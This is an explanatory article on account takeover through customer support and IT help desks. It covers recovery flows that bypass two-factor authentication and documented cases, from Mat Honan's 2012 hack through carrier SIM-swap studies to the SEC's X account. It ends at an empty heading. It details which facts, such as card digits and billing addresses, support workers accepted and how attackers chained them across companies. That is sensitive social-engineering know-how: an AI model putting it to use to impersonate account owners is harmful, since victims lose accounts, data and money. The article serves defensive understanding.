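# Account takeover through customer support and IT help desks, from human staff to AI support agents

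## How account recovery lets support workers override two-factor authentication

In an account takeover, someone gains control of another person's online account. Many takeovers start with a stolen password. Others go through support workers, such as customer service staff at a phone carrier or game company, or a firm's internal IT help desk. These workers can restore access for people who cannot log in, and attackers have long posed as people who are locked out. In the best-known early case, in 2012, Apple's phone support let a hacker into the journalist Mat Honan's account after the hacker gave a billing address and four digits of a card number. Companies have since made logins much harder to attack. Some have also given part of the support work to AI support agents, which are programs built on language models that answer requests and can act on accounts.

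### Logging in, and losing the means to do it

A website cannot directly tell who is at the keyboard, so it asks for proofs of identity. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts these proofs into something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or a security key) and something you are (a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different types. In two-factor authentication (2FA), the second factor is the proof required in addition to the password.

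The most familiar second factor is a short code, which is either texted to the owner's registered phone or generated by an authenticator app. The app and the service share a secret key, and each computes the same code from that key and the current time. A stolen password alone is then not enough to log in. However, a fake login page can collect both the password and the code, and the attacker can enter them on the real site before the code expires. For this reason, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classes passwords, texted codes and app codes as not phishing-resistant. Texted codes are also vulnerable to SIM swaps, in which an attacker gets the victim's number moved to a SIM card the attacker holds and receives the codes there.

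Passkeys protect against fake login pages. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The service keeps the public key, and the private key stays on the owner's device. At login, the service sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature. The device signs only for the web address where the owner created the passkey, so a fake site receives nothing it can reuse. The owner also has no code to read out to a stranger. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), a survey report from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes the technology, counts 5 billion passkeys in use. Three quarters of the 11,000 consumers surveyed had enabled passkeys on at least some accounts.

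Accounts protected by passkeys still need a recovery procedure, because users can lose the device that holds the passkey. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists this as a drawback of passkeys, although it also lists removing the need for credential recovery as a benefit. Many people now use synced passkeys, which a provider such as Apple or Google copies between their devices, but *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) points out that security then depends mainly on that provider. The user's account with the provider also needs a recovery procedure.

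Account recovery is the procedure that restores access for someone who cannot log in normally. It has to work without the usual proofs of identity, because the person asking says they have lost them. The company can instead rely on a code the owner printed out in advance, a message to a second email address, a fresh check of an identity document, or a conversation with a support worker. NIST permits that last method if the company has analysed and documented the risk. It also tells companies to generally assume that someone else has a lost device. The difficulty for the support desk is that the owner of a missing phone and the thief who took it will tell the same story.

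In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer multi-factor authentication (MFA). Contacting support was the most commonly documented way to recover an account after losing the second factor, at 491 sites, followed by backup codes at 451. Another 321 sites documented no recovery method. The researchers then opened accounts on 71 sites, switched on MFA, waited at least a week and reported that they had lost a backpack with their phone and wallet in it. They got back into 37 accounts. For 26 of those, access to the account's email inbox was enough, and four sites let them in immediately without asking anything. Two business services expected the account to belong to a team with an administrator, but they sent the request to approve removing MFA to the same inbox that the recovery request had come from, so the researchers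 approved it themselves.

The experiment shows that on many sites the second factor protects an account only as well as the owner's email does. Every message came from the correct email address, so the experiment does not show that a complete stranger would have succeeded.

### What a support console can do

Support workers act through a support console, the internal tool with which they view and change other people's accounts. What it offers varies by company, but a few actions recur in the cases from 2012 onwards:

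- Resetting the password, usually by issuing a temporary one or sending a reset link.
- Removing the second factor, after which whoever logs in next can register a device of their own.
- Changing the email address on the account. Reset links, and often the security warnings as well, then go to the new address.
- At a phone carrier, moving a number to another SIM card. This touches nothing inside the victim's bank or email account, but every texted code now reaches a different phone.

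These powers are standard in corporate software. Okta sells login systems to companies, and its help desk administrator role includes permission to reset passwords, reset MFA and unlock accounts. Okta's *Is it Possible to Remove "Reset Password" Permissions* says the role's permissions cannot be changed. In Entra, Microsoft's equivalent product, an authentication administrator can add a phone number to receive another user's codes, or delete that user's registered numbers and authenticator apps. Oracle's *Understand Administrator Roles* also lists the power to generate bypass codes.

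*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) offers a simple way to work out how much this matters to someone with a passkey. It grades each method of access as low for things a person knows, medium for codes from apps or texts, and high for hardware such as security keys. If a login requires several methods together, the combination gets the grade of the strongest, since an attacker has to beat them all. If any one of several methods is enough to get in, the account gets the grade of the weakest.

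Now take an imaginary account that its owner opens only with a passkey, and grade the passkey high. The company also runs a phone line for people who have lost their devices. The worker there asks for a name and a billing address, then registers a new device for the caller. Those are things a person knows, so the line grades low:

security of the account = min(passkey, phone line) = min(high, low) = low

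The attacker never has to touch the passkey. Nor would a better passkey help the owner, because the minimum depends on the phone line.

Büttner and Gruschka applied their method to the settings of 94 Google users and 91 Apple users. No Google account reached the top grade, mostly because of recovery email addresses, though the researchers gave every such address a low grade without being able to inspect it. For Apple, they left out recovery through customer service, which their graphs could not easily represent. Under their rule, adding a support line with a low grade would lower the grade of every account it can recover.

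*Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) states the design principle that recovery may be less convenient than the main login, since people seldom need it, but should not be easier to defeat. It is hard to say how many organisations meet that standard. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 89% of 1,400 organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access after a passkey was lost, and about half of those credited a secure administrative recovery process. The survey measured confidence and did not test whether someone could talk their way through the process.

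### Facts as proof, and the confused deputy

Talking one's way through account recovery is a form of social engineering. NIST's *social engineering* entry covers deceiving people into revealing sensitive information or granting unauthorised access, typically by winning their trust. The attacker's false identity and story are called the pretext. The pretext rarely needs to be elaborate to work on a support desk, because customers who have lost a phone and employees locked out before a meeting call every day.

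Support workers usually guard against impostors by asking questions. NIST's *Knowledge-Based Verification (KBV)* entry describes this as checking a person's knowledge of private information to verify the identity they claim. Workers may ask about billing addresses, card digits, dates of birth or recent purchases. But account owners have to share such facts with shops, employers and delivery firms, which makes them poor secrets, and owners often can't change them after a leak.

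Knowledge checks can also reject the account's real owner. Amft and colleagues cite two older experiments on security questions, such as the name of a first pet. In the 2009 experiment, acquaintances guessed the answer in 17% of attempts, and 20% of users forgot their own answers within six months. In the 2015 experiment, 40% of participants could not remember their answers when they needed them for recovery. An impostor who has prepared with leaked records may well answer more fluently than the owner.

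Even a careful support worker is in an awkward position that computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

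The customer didn't have permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission when carrying out the customer's request. Hardy traced the fault to a program running with "authority stemming from two sources", its operators and its user, with no way to keep them apart. He argued that checking for forbidden file names would not have fixed the problem, because there were other sensitive files and more would be added.

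A support worker answering a call is in a similar position to the compiler. The caller names an account, as the customer named a file. The console confirms that the worker may reset passwords and carries out the reset. In the simplest design, the reset goes through whether or not the caller owns the account. Unlike the compiler, the worker is supposed to check ownership, but does so by talking to the caller, outside the console.

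Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would have had to supply a token for the billing file, and had none. A support desk can do something similar by sending a code to the owner's registered device and setting the console not to proceed without it. This works well for callers who still have the device, but someone who has truly lost everything has no token to give, so the worker must again rely on judgement.

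### Repeated calls

Judgement varies from one worker to the next, and a refused caller can hang up and try again. Suppose each call succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n calls fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 20% chance of success (p = 0.2), an attacker who makes ten independent calls (n = 10) has about an 89% chance of getting through at least once. These numbers are invented, but repeated calls raise the attacker's chance for any p between 0 and 1. Even a fairly strict-sounding desk that turns away four impostors in five would let a patient attacker through most of the time. Halving p to 0.1 only lowers the chance over ten calls to 65%. To keep it under 10%, the desk would have to reject the attacker about 99 times in 100.

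An attacker's chances of success may not be independent from one call to the next. Later calls get harder if workers note each refusal on the account and colleagues read the notes, but easier if the attacker learns from refusals which questions to expect. Login pages have limited repeated attempts for years, and NIST requires services to limit the number of failed attempts on an account. A help desk can't enforce such a limit across ten calls to ten different workers unless it keeps a shared count.

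### Stricter checks and locked-out owners

The obvious response is to make p very small, and some companies have done so. The code-hosting site GitHub warns in *Recovering your account if you lose your 2FA credentials* that support will not restore an account with 2FA if its owner has lost both the second factor and every recovery method, so the owner loses the account permanently. GitHub's *New 2FA account recovery options via password reset flow* (2023) describes a narrow exception, in which staff review requests by hand, but only from people who can verify their email address and supply a recovery factor, such as a device they have used before. According to IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, users of the discussion site Reddit who have lost their password, devices and backup codes also have no way to recover their accounts.

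Real owners can also be locked out. In the 71-site experiment, the researchers permanently lost 30 of their own accounts. Ten sites refused under a strict policy. Thirteen asked for identity documents or similar evidence, which the researchers declined to send, so an owner willing to send it might have recovered the account. At six more, the researchers found no usable way to reach support. The sites' reasoning could be arbitrary. Some restored a barely used account because doing so could hurt nobody, and others refused because the owner could simply open a new one.

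Büttner and Gruschka found that 17 of their 91 Apple users and 10 of their 94 Google users could lose their accounts by losing a single means of access, almost always their main phone. A company with millions of customers will hear from locked-out users every day, and most of them will be telling the truth. How strict recovery should be depends on what the account protects. Losing a discussion-forum login is a nuisance, but losing an email account used to reset other passwords can be a disaster, whether the owner is locked out or a thief has taken the account.

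### Three routes through a worker

So far the worker has been honest and mistaken. Attackers have also reached support consoles in two other ways, and the defences differ.

When an attacker successfully poses as the account owner, the worker makes the change. Better checks on callers help prevent this, as do consoles that enforce those checks.

An attacker who steals a support worker's login can sign in to the console as that worker and change a victim's account without calling support about it. This happened at Twitter in 2020. According to the New York financial regulator's account, quoted in the National Law Review, hackers directed employees to a copy of the company's remote-access page and typed the captured details into the real page as they arrived. This sent MFA prompts to the employees' phones, and some employees approved them. Stricter questions for customers would not have prevented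 this, but a phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey for every employee, would have blocked this method.

Login security and identity checks don't stop an attacker who bribes a support worker, because the worker's login is genuine and the worker already knows that the attacker doesn't own the account. The company can only limit what one worker may do alone, such as by requiring a second person to approve the removal of a second factor, and keep records that show who made each change.

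## 2012 to 2016: Billing details accepted as proof of identity

In 2005 and 2006, investigators working for the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) tried to find out which board member was leaking to the press. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) accuses HP of getting phone records by pretexting, including by having investigators call phone carriers' customer service and pose as directors, employees and journalists. *Verizon Sues HP Pretexters* (Sutherland, 2006) describes a series of attempts alleged in a separate lawsuit by the carrier Verizon Wireless. A caller posing as a Verizon employee failed to get into a director's online account. Three days later, a caller persuaded customer service to turn off text messages to the director's phone, and within minutes another had changed the email address and user ID on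 his account. According to Fortune (2006), a subcontractor allegedly needed only the phone number and last four digits of the Social Security number of a former director, Tom Perkins, to open his records. At House hearings on the trade in such data, a subcommittee chairman called the Social Security number the "primary key" for pretexters and spoke of tens of thousands of victims (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Internet Data Brokers*, 2006).

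### The attack on Mat Honan

On 3 August 2012, hackers attacked Mat Honan, a senior writer at the technology magazine Wired, because they wanted his Twitter username, @mat. Hackers prize short or single-word usernames, often called "OG" handles, which can be resold. One of the attackers, who went by Phobia, gave Honan the impression that holding one even briefly earned respect.

Phobia explained the method after Honan promised not to press charges. Honan's colleagues at Wired later corroborated Phobia's account by making the same kinds of calls and getting the same results.

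The attackers looked for a route to the handle through Honan's Twitter profile, which linked to his website, where they found his Gmail address. He had not turned on two-factor authentication at Google, so Google's recovery page showed them a partly hidden backup address, m••••n@me.com. Phobia guessed the missing letters, according to The Register's *Amazon exploited by hacker in scribe's epic Apple iCloud pwn* (2012). The address belonged to an Apple account, and the attackers already knew that Apple's phone support would ask for a billing address and the last four digits of a payment card. They found the billing address in Whois, the public record of who has registered a web domain, and phoned Amazon to get the digits.

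In the first call, the hackers asked to add a card to Honan's Amazon account. The support worker asked for the name, email address and billing address on the account, and they had all three. The check was probably so light because adding a card to someone else's account seems harmless. Then they called again, said they had lost access to the account, and gave the number of the card they had just added as proof of identity. Amazon let them add a new email address, which they used to get into the account.

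Amazon's payment page hid most of each stored card number but displayed the last four digits, as shop receipts do. The attackers phoned Apple with those digits. Honan told ProPublica that the first call came at 4:33 p.m., according to Apple's records, and that the attackers were deleting his account a few minutes later. Apple's support accepted the email address, the billing address and the four digits, and issued a temporary password. The Register notes that this bypassed the security questions Honan had set up. Apple presumably reasoned that a caller who knew the four digits and the billing address was probably the cardholder, though shops Honan had paid could know both too.

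The temporary password gave the attackers access to Honan's me.com inbox, where Google sent the password reset for his Gmail account. They then used the Gmail account to get into his Twitter account, @mat, and posted racist and homophobic messages there for a couple of hours. They also posted from the account of the technology site Gizmodo, a former employer of Honan's, because it was still linked to his. The Gizmodo account had hundreds of thousands of followers.

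The Apple account also controlled a feature for erasing lost or stolen devices, and the attackers used it on Honan's iPhone, iPad and MacBook. The MacBook asked for a four-digit PIN that would have stopped the erasure, but Apple let whoever ordered the erasure choose that PIN, so only the attackers knew it. In an interview the following week, Alabama Public Radio's *Hackers Wreak Havoc On 'Wired' Writer's Digital Life* (2012), Honan said he had recovered his Google account but not the files on the Mac, which included a year and a half of photographs of his daughter.

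Honan blamed himself for not using two-factor authentication at Google, though he said it would have protected his Google account but not his Apple account.

### Apple's explanation and Wired's test

Apple said in a statement that it required "multiple forms of verification" before resetting a password, and that in this case its internal policies "were not followed completely". It did not say which policy the worker had broken. According to MacRumors, Wired then got into another Apple account with only a billing address and four digits of a card number. Honan said he and his colleagues had done this repeatedly.

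These accounts can both be true. Apple may have had a written policy that required more, while phone workers routinely accepted less. Wired's test makes it hard to believe that Honan was just unlucky to reach a careless worker. If one worker in twenty skipped the proper check, two test calls to randomly chosen workers would both succeed only once in 400 tries (1/20 × 1/20). The proportion is invented, and Wired may have made calls that failed, but repeated success suggests that the technique worked because of how the support line normally operated.

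Amazon and Apple both acted within days. Amazon told ABC News that it had closed the "reported exploit" on the Monday after the attack (Stern, 2012, *A Persistent Hacker and the Destruction of an Online Life*). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *As hacking victim's story spreads, Apple and Amazon tighten security*, Amazon customers could no longer change the email address or card on an account by phone. Apple temporarily stopped issuing passwords over the phone, which had been the easier way in, and sent people to its website, where they had to answer security questions.

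Each company removed its phone workers' ability to take a certain action, rather than asking them to be more careful. A persuasive caller can't talk a worker into a change the worker is unable to make, but an honest customer who needs that change has to find another way to make it.

### Second factors that support could get around

Two other victims had the protection that Honan lacked. The first was Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites. He was attacked two months before Honan and described the attack in Cloudflare's *Post Mortem* (2012), which he updated as he learned more.

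On 1 June 2012 a hacker phoned the carrier AT&T and claimed to be Prince. According to AT&T's logs, the caller failed the account's security question, but the support worker then accepted the last four digits of Prince's Social Security number. This puzzled Prince, because the account was a company one and should not have held his personal number. He wrote that even the company's tax number should not have been enough under AT&T's policies. The worker redirected his voicemail to a number the hacker controlled.

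After that, the hacker did not need to deceive anyone else. Google's automated phone system left Prince's account recovery code in the new voicemail box. The hacker used the code to get into Prince's personal Gmail account, which Prince had listed as the recovery address for his work email. The work account required a second factor, but a flaw in Google's recovery procedure let the hacker reset the password without it. Google stressed that the flaw was in account recovery, not in two-step verification itself. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw had potentially exposed many of Google's business customers.

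Cloudflare's own mistake was to send copies of customers' password-reset emails to an administrative account, which the hacker could now read. The hacker used one of these emails to get into a customer's Cloudflare account and redirect the customer's website, which appears to have been the aim all along. Prince writes in *The Four Critical Security Flaws that Resulted in Last Friday's Hack* that the attack took less than two hours, and he lists one failure at AT&T, two at Google and one at Cloudflare.

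Google's system worked as designed when it left the code on the voicemail of the right phone number. It could not detect that AT&T had moved the voicemail that morning at the request of a caller who had failed the security question. This is relevant to the later question of what happens when software does the checking.

Google fixed the flaw and removed voice calls from Gmail recovery, and Cloudflare stopped copying the reset emails. AT&T assured Prince that nobody could redirect text messages in the same way, but he still removed every verification method that relied on a phone network. This was a sensible precaution, because many SIM swaps followed.

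Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, also had a second factor on his PayPal account, which required a code from an electronic key fob as well as a password. On Christmas Eve 2015, as he recounted on Krebs on Security (2015), PayPal emailed him to say that someone had added a new address to the account. He removed it, changed his password and phoned PayPal. The support worker told him that the attacker had logged in with his username and password, and promised to monitor the account.

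Twenty minutes later, the same email address was back on the account. By the time Krebs reached a computer, the attacker had changed the password and removed Krebs's email address. PayPal locked the account after the attacker tried to send Krebs's money to an address linked to Junaid Hussain, a propagandist for the militant group ISIS who had reportedly died in a drone strike. Krebs lost no money.

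On a second call, a supervisor told Krebs that the attacker had phoned support, posed as him, and got the password reset by giving the last four digits of Krebs's Social Security number and of an old credit card. The first worker had misdiagnosed the attack, so Krebs had spent the morning replacing a password that nobody had stolen, while the attacker could still get it reset by phone. Krebs didn't know whether PayPal had switched off the key fob or just hadn't asked for a code after the reset.

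A bank can cancel a stolen card so that thieves can't spend with it, but PayPal still accepted digits from an old card as evidence of a caller's identity. Criminals had posted Krebs's personal details online over the years.

PayPal had also held Krebs's mobile number for years, but the supervisor said the company had no way to use it to check his identity. Krebs had to send a copy of his driving licence to get back into his account. He pointed out that several online services would produce a convincing fake.

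### Facts that support workers gave away

Amazon's website displayed the digits that Honan's attackers needed. In two later cases, the attackers reportedly got what they needed by talking to support workers.

Naoki Hiroshima, a software developer, owned the Twitter handle @N, for which he said someone had once offered him $50,000. In January 2014 an attacker took over his account at GoDaddy, which hosted his web domain and so controlled where his email went. The attacker tried to reset the Twitter password but failed. According to Silicon UK's *GoDaddy And PayPal Blamed In Twitter Handle Extortion*, the email redirection was slow to take effect, and Hiroshima had meanwhile changed the address on his Twitter account. The attacker then offered to return the GoDaddy account in exchange for the handle, and Hiroshima accepted.

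The attacker later told Hiroshima that he had phoned PayPal and obtained the last four digits of Hiroshima's card. He did so by posing as a PayPal employee, according to The Daily Dot. Entrepreneur reported that he then told GoDaddy he had lost the card but remembered those four digits, and that the worker let him guess the first two. Because the opening digits of a card number identify the card network, there were far fewer than a hundred plausible pairs to guess from.

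GoDaddy admitted most of its part in a statement printed in EcommerceBytes' *eBay Denies Claim of PayPal Security Breach*, which said that the hacker already had much of the necessary information and tricked an employee into providing the rest. PayPal said that its records show a failed attempt to get information about Hiroshima, and that it disclosed no card details, according to American Banker's *PayPal Responds to @N's Reported Credential Theft*. The only source for the claim that PayPal did disclose them is the attacker, who had just committed extortion. But he knew something about the card when he called GoDaddy, so if PayPal is right, he got the digits from a source that nobody has identified.

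The attacker had replaced all the details on Hiroshima's GoDaddy account, so his true answers to GoDaddy's questions no longer matched its records, and the company refused to let him back in. He eventually recovered the account, and SC Media's *Twitter contacts extorted user, restores coveted '@N' handle* reports that Twitter later gave him back the handle.

In a case from January 2016, an impostor got personal details about Eric Springer, a former Amazon developer, from Amazon customer support. The impostor did not take over his Amazon account, but the details could have helped someone take over his other accounts. Springer asked for the transcript after getting an email thanking him for a support contact he had not made. According to *Amazon Customer Support Has Gaping Security Hole* (Hackett, 2016), the transcript showed that the impostor had given Springer's name, his email address and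 a street address from Whois. The street address was that of a hotel in his postcode area, which Springer had used to register his domains so that his home address stayed private. The support worker accepted it and, when the impostor asked where the latest order was going, revealed Springer's real address. Springer wrote that the attacker also got his phone number, and that these details were enough to persuade his bank to issue a new copy of his credit card.

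Springer asked Amazon to put a warning on his account. An impostor then used the address from the first conversation to get a newer address. A third attempt apparently also succeeded.

Amazon's changes in 2012 had stopped callers from changing the email address or card on an account, but the people impersonating Springer only needed a worker to look at the account and answer questions about it. To the worker, this looked like ordinary customer service.

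### How a fact becomes a key somewhere else

Across these cases, support workers accepted a small set of facts as proof, and almost all of those facts were available elsewhere.

| Fact | Where an attacker could get it | Who accepted it as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Billing or street address | Domain records and phone directories | Amazon and Apple in 2012; Amazon in 2016, when the address was fake |
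| Number of a card on the account | The attackers had added the card themselves | Amazon in 2012 |
| Last four digits of a card | Receipts and the payment page of a shop account | Apple in 2012, GoDaddy in 2014, PayPal in 2015 |
| Last four digits of a Social Security number | Leaked records that criminals post or sell | AT&T in 2012, PayPal in 2015 |
| An earlier delivery address | Amazon's own support, in a previous conversation | Amazon in 2016 |

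Shops display the last four digits of a card so that customers can tell their cards apart, and a support desk can ask for the same digits as a quick identity check. Each practice can be safe on its own, but together they let an attacker get the digits from one company and use them at another. Neither company has a reason to ask what the other does. Graham Cluley, a security consultant quoted by The Register, said both companies were to blame for the Honan attack, because Amazon had made it too easy to add a card to an account and Apple had given too much access to anyone who knew the last four digits.

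The earlier rule that an account is only as secure as its weakest recovery method therefore applies across companies. Even if Apple had listed and correctly graded every way into Honan's account, the grade for "last four digits" would still have depended on how Amazon ran its phone line. Neither company would have seen an obvious attack as it happened. Amazon saw a customer add a card and then ask for help logging in. Apple saw a customer who had forgotten a password. Google sent a reset to the backup address on file, and Twitter sent one to the registered email account. Only the attackers saw all the steps together, and they knew from experience what each company would accept.

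Cluley suggested that Apple could have asked about recent purchases instead. That might have stopped these attackers, but purchase details can also be obtained from shops, emails and support workers, so changing the question mainly changes where an attacker has to go first. Sony's support later got into trouble by accepting transaction numbers as proof of identity.

Springer instead wanted companies to refuse support to anyone who could not log in, with a narrow and strict exception for forgotten passwords. This would have worked for questions about a delivery, because a customer with a parcel on the way can usually log in. It does less for account recovery, where the requests fall under the exception.

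### Broken rules and bad rules

When an impostor gets through, a support worker may have ignored the company's rule or followed an inadequate one. Training helps if workers are breaking the rule, but if the rule itself is inadequate, training makes them let impostors in more consistently.

AT&T's handling of Prince's account is the clearest case of a broken rule here, because the worker went ahead after the caller failed the account's security question. GoDaddy's case looks similar, since a check that asks for card digits presumably isn't meant to let the caller keep guessing. The company promised changes to employee training. It could also have changed the support console so that a worker had to type in the caller's digits and could not continue after a wrong answer, which would have kept the rule from depending on the worker's patience with a sympathetic caller.

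Amazon's phone procedure in 2012 was flawed. The workers who took the two calls seem to have done what Amazon expected of them, and the company fixed the problem by changing the procedure. The 2016 case probably also resulted from a flawed procedure. Motherboard, a technology news site, repeated the trick successfully, and Reddit users posted that it had worked for them too. People who tried and failed had less reason to post, so these reports don't show how often the trick worked, but it worked for too many people to be explained by one worker's mistake.

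Apple and PayPal said that their workers had broken company rules, but the evidence for that is weaker. Wired's tests undercut Apple's explanation. In a statement on the Krebs case, PayPal said that "our standard procedures were not followed" (Boing Boing, *Paypal rolls out the welcome mat for hackers*, 2016). That may be true, but PayPal did not say what the procedures were. Companies have a reason to prefer this explanation, because it implies that the system is sound and one person made a mistake. If many workers make the same mistake, customers are no safer than they would be if company rules required it.

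Springer guessed that 9,999 of every 10,000 support requests are genuine, so workers learn to assume that all of them are. At that rate, a worker who handles 50 requests a day would meet an impostor about once in 200 working days and get little practice at recognising one. The warning on Springer's account was supposed to make up for this, but it depended on a busy worker reading it and acting on it.

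Prince and Krebs each got stronger protection than a note. AT&T let Prince set a passcode that was required for any change to the account, though many of its support workers didn't seem to know the option existed. PayPal locked Krebs's account against all changes. He got the lock through a contact at the company, and he doubted that most PayPal users had one.

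## 2016 to 2025: SIM swaps through phone carriers' customer service

Matthew Prince removed every login method that relied on a phone network after a hacker got AT&T to redirect his voicemail in 2012. Many websites, however, texted login codes to their users, and some also let people reset forgotten passwords by text. Support workers at phone carriers, who had no connection with these websites, could now let someone into an account on any of them.

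### How a number moves to another SIM

A SIM is the chip that identifies a phone to the mobile network. The carrier keeps a record that pairs each phone number with one SIM and uses this record to route calls and texts. When a customer gets a new SIM, the carrier replaces the old chip's serial number in the record with the new one. The old phone then loses service, and calls and texts go to the new SIM. The change often takes effect immediately, while moving a number to a different carrier, known as a port-out, can take several days.

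A website that texts a code can't see this change, just as Google could not see in 2012 that AT&T had redirected Prince's voicemail.

Many newer phones use an eSIM, a built-in chip onto which the owner downloads a profile from the carrier. *Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol* (2022) explains that an attacker who poses as the customer when ordering a profile may be able to take over the number, just as with a plastic SIM card. Protection still depends partly on how the carrier checks who is ordering.

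### Fifty calls to five carriers

Four Princeton researchers tested those checks in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020). They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten each with AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon, Tracfone and US Mobile, and used each one for at least a week to build a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service about every account, said the SIM seemed faulty, and asked to move the number to a new SIM.

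The assistants played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number. When a support worker asked for something this attacker would not know, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. They then stayed on the line and waited for the next question, without pleading, faking a caller ID or asking for a manager.

| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | What got the caller through |
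|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No check passed (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | No check passed (3) |

The three largest carriers did have better checks, and they used them first. Every carrier that supported PINs began by asking for one. In all ten calls, T-Mobile's workers asked for the PIN, then a code texted to the customer's current phone, then recently dialled numbers. A caller who failed the first two checks could still get through by passing the third, because one correct answer outweighed all the earlier failures. The stronger checks therefore added almost no protection.

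The fallback questions were weak because an outsider could influence the answers. Anyone could pay towards someone else's prepaid account without proving who they were, and would then know the latest payment. Workers who asked about call records usually wanted details of outgoing calls, which an attacker would have to trick the customer into making. But in four cases they accepted details of incoming calls, which anyone can create by phoning the customer. Mat Honan's attackers had exploited the same kind of flaw at Amazon in 2012.

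Tracfone and US Mobile, which sell service over other companies' networks, asked no questions that the simulated attacker could answer correctly. In all nine successful SIM swaps at these two carriers, workers went ahead without a correct answer. *Security policy audits* (2022), a later account of the experiment, describes workers who forgot to ask, gave hints or continued after failed checks. One AT&T worker gave the month of a payment and told the caller whether each guess at the day was closer. Three US Mobile workers gave out the full billing address before verifying anything.

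Lee and colleagues concluded that the carriers' systems let workers change an account without a successful check. Workers could also see the answers on their screens, which made it easy to help a caller who seemed forgetful. The researchers recommended better training but said it would not be enough without technical safeguards. They also wanted carriers to stop offering one question after another, for example by delaying the swap for 24 hours and warning the customer after a failed check.

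### What the calls can and cannot show

In total, 39 of the 50 calls (78%) succeeded. In 2021 Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, said the study had found that four in five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeeded. Lee and colleagues quote her on the study's website. Her number is right, but her description is too broad, because the researchers tested their own prepaid accounts at five carriers and did not sample real attacks.

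The researchers called their result a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve, since attackers can also buy leaked data and pressure workers. That is reasonable for prepaid accounts in 2019, but ten calls per carrier is a small sample. A carrier that turned away one in four such callers would still let all ten through about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

Prepaid plans made up 21% of US wireless connections, about 77 million. Most other customers had postpaid plans, which require a credit check, so the researchers could open only one such account at each of the three largest carriers. After one call to each in December 2019, they concluded very tentatively that some carriers might check postpaid customers more strictly than prepaid ones. Prepaid plans are often marketed to people on low incomes, who may therefore have had the weakest protection. When the researchers asked for extra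 safeguards on prepaid accounts in September 2019, none of the five carriers had any.

In January 2020, T-Mobile told the researchers that, after reading their work, it had stopped using call logs to identify customers. That change alone blocked the method used in all ten successful calls to T-Mobile. The results therefore don't show how likely a carrier is to transfer a customer's number to an attacker in 2026.

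### Websites where the phone number was enough

To find out what an attacker could do with a stolen number, the researchers also opened accounts on 145 websites that offered texted codes as a second factor. They sorted the possible settings into three groups. Secure settings did not depend on texts. With insecure settings, an attacker who had the phone number also needed the password. With doubly insecure settings, the phone number alone was enough, because the site would text it both the password reset and the second factor.

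At 83 of the 145 sites, the recommended or compulsory setting was insecure. Seventeen sites allowed doubly insecure settings, under which whoever received the texts had both factors. Thirteen of those sites recommended these settings or used them by default.

Careful users could also be exposed without knowing it. Seven sites turned on texted codes without telling the user, and left them on even if the user later chose a stronger method. At four of them, this made the account doubly insecure. The researchers had to exclude sites that required identity documents, payment or a business account, so the sample may not represent banks well.

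The researchers reported the problem to all 17 sites. Nine had still not fixed it when the final paper came out, partly because the companies' processes for receiving such reports had failed.

### The SEC's X account

On 9 January 2024, a post on the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, a decision investors had been waiting for. According to Fortune's *Alabama man pleads guilty to role in SEC social media account hack* (2025), the price of bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then fell to around $45,200 after the SEC denied the report. The SEC approved the funds the next day.

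The attackers gained access to the SEC's X account through a phone store. Legal Newsline's *Alabama man sentenced for hacking SEC's social media account* reports that co-conspirators gave Eric Council Jr., an Alabama man in his twenties, the personal details of someone with access to the account, and that he made a fake identity card with a card printer. He visited AT&T and Apple stores in Huntsville and Birmingham, according to court records cited in *Man Who Hacked SEC, Caused Bitcoin Value to Plummet Sentenced* (Robinson, 2025). Prosecutors said he persuaded a phone store to give him a SIM linked to the victim's number, received the access codes for the X account and passed them to others, who published the post.

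Lee and colleagues had suggested letting customers block account changes requested by phone, so that changes could be made only in a shop. That would stop someone calling from another country, but Council was willing to go in person. A shop worker can compare the photograph on an ID card with the person holding it, but this does not show whether the card is genuine, and Council's card presumably passed the comparison.

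Council pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft and access device fraud. He admitted receiving about $50,000 for SIM swaps over the previous six months, according to the US Department of Justice. In May 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, according to The Record's *Hack of SEC social media account earns 14-month prison sentence*.

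### Two customers who sought damages from their carriers

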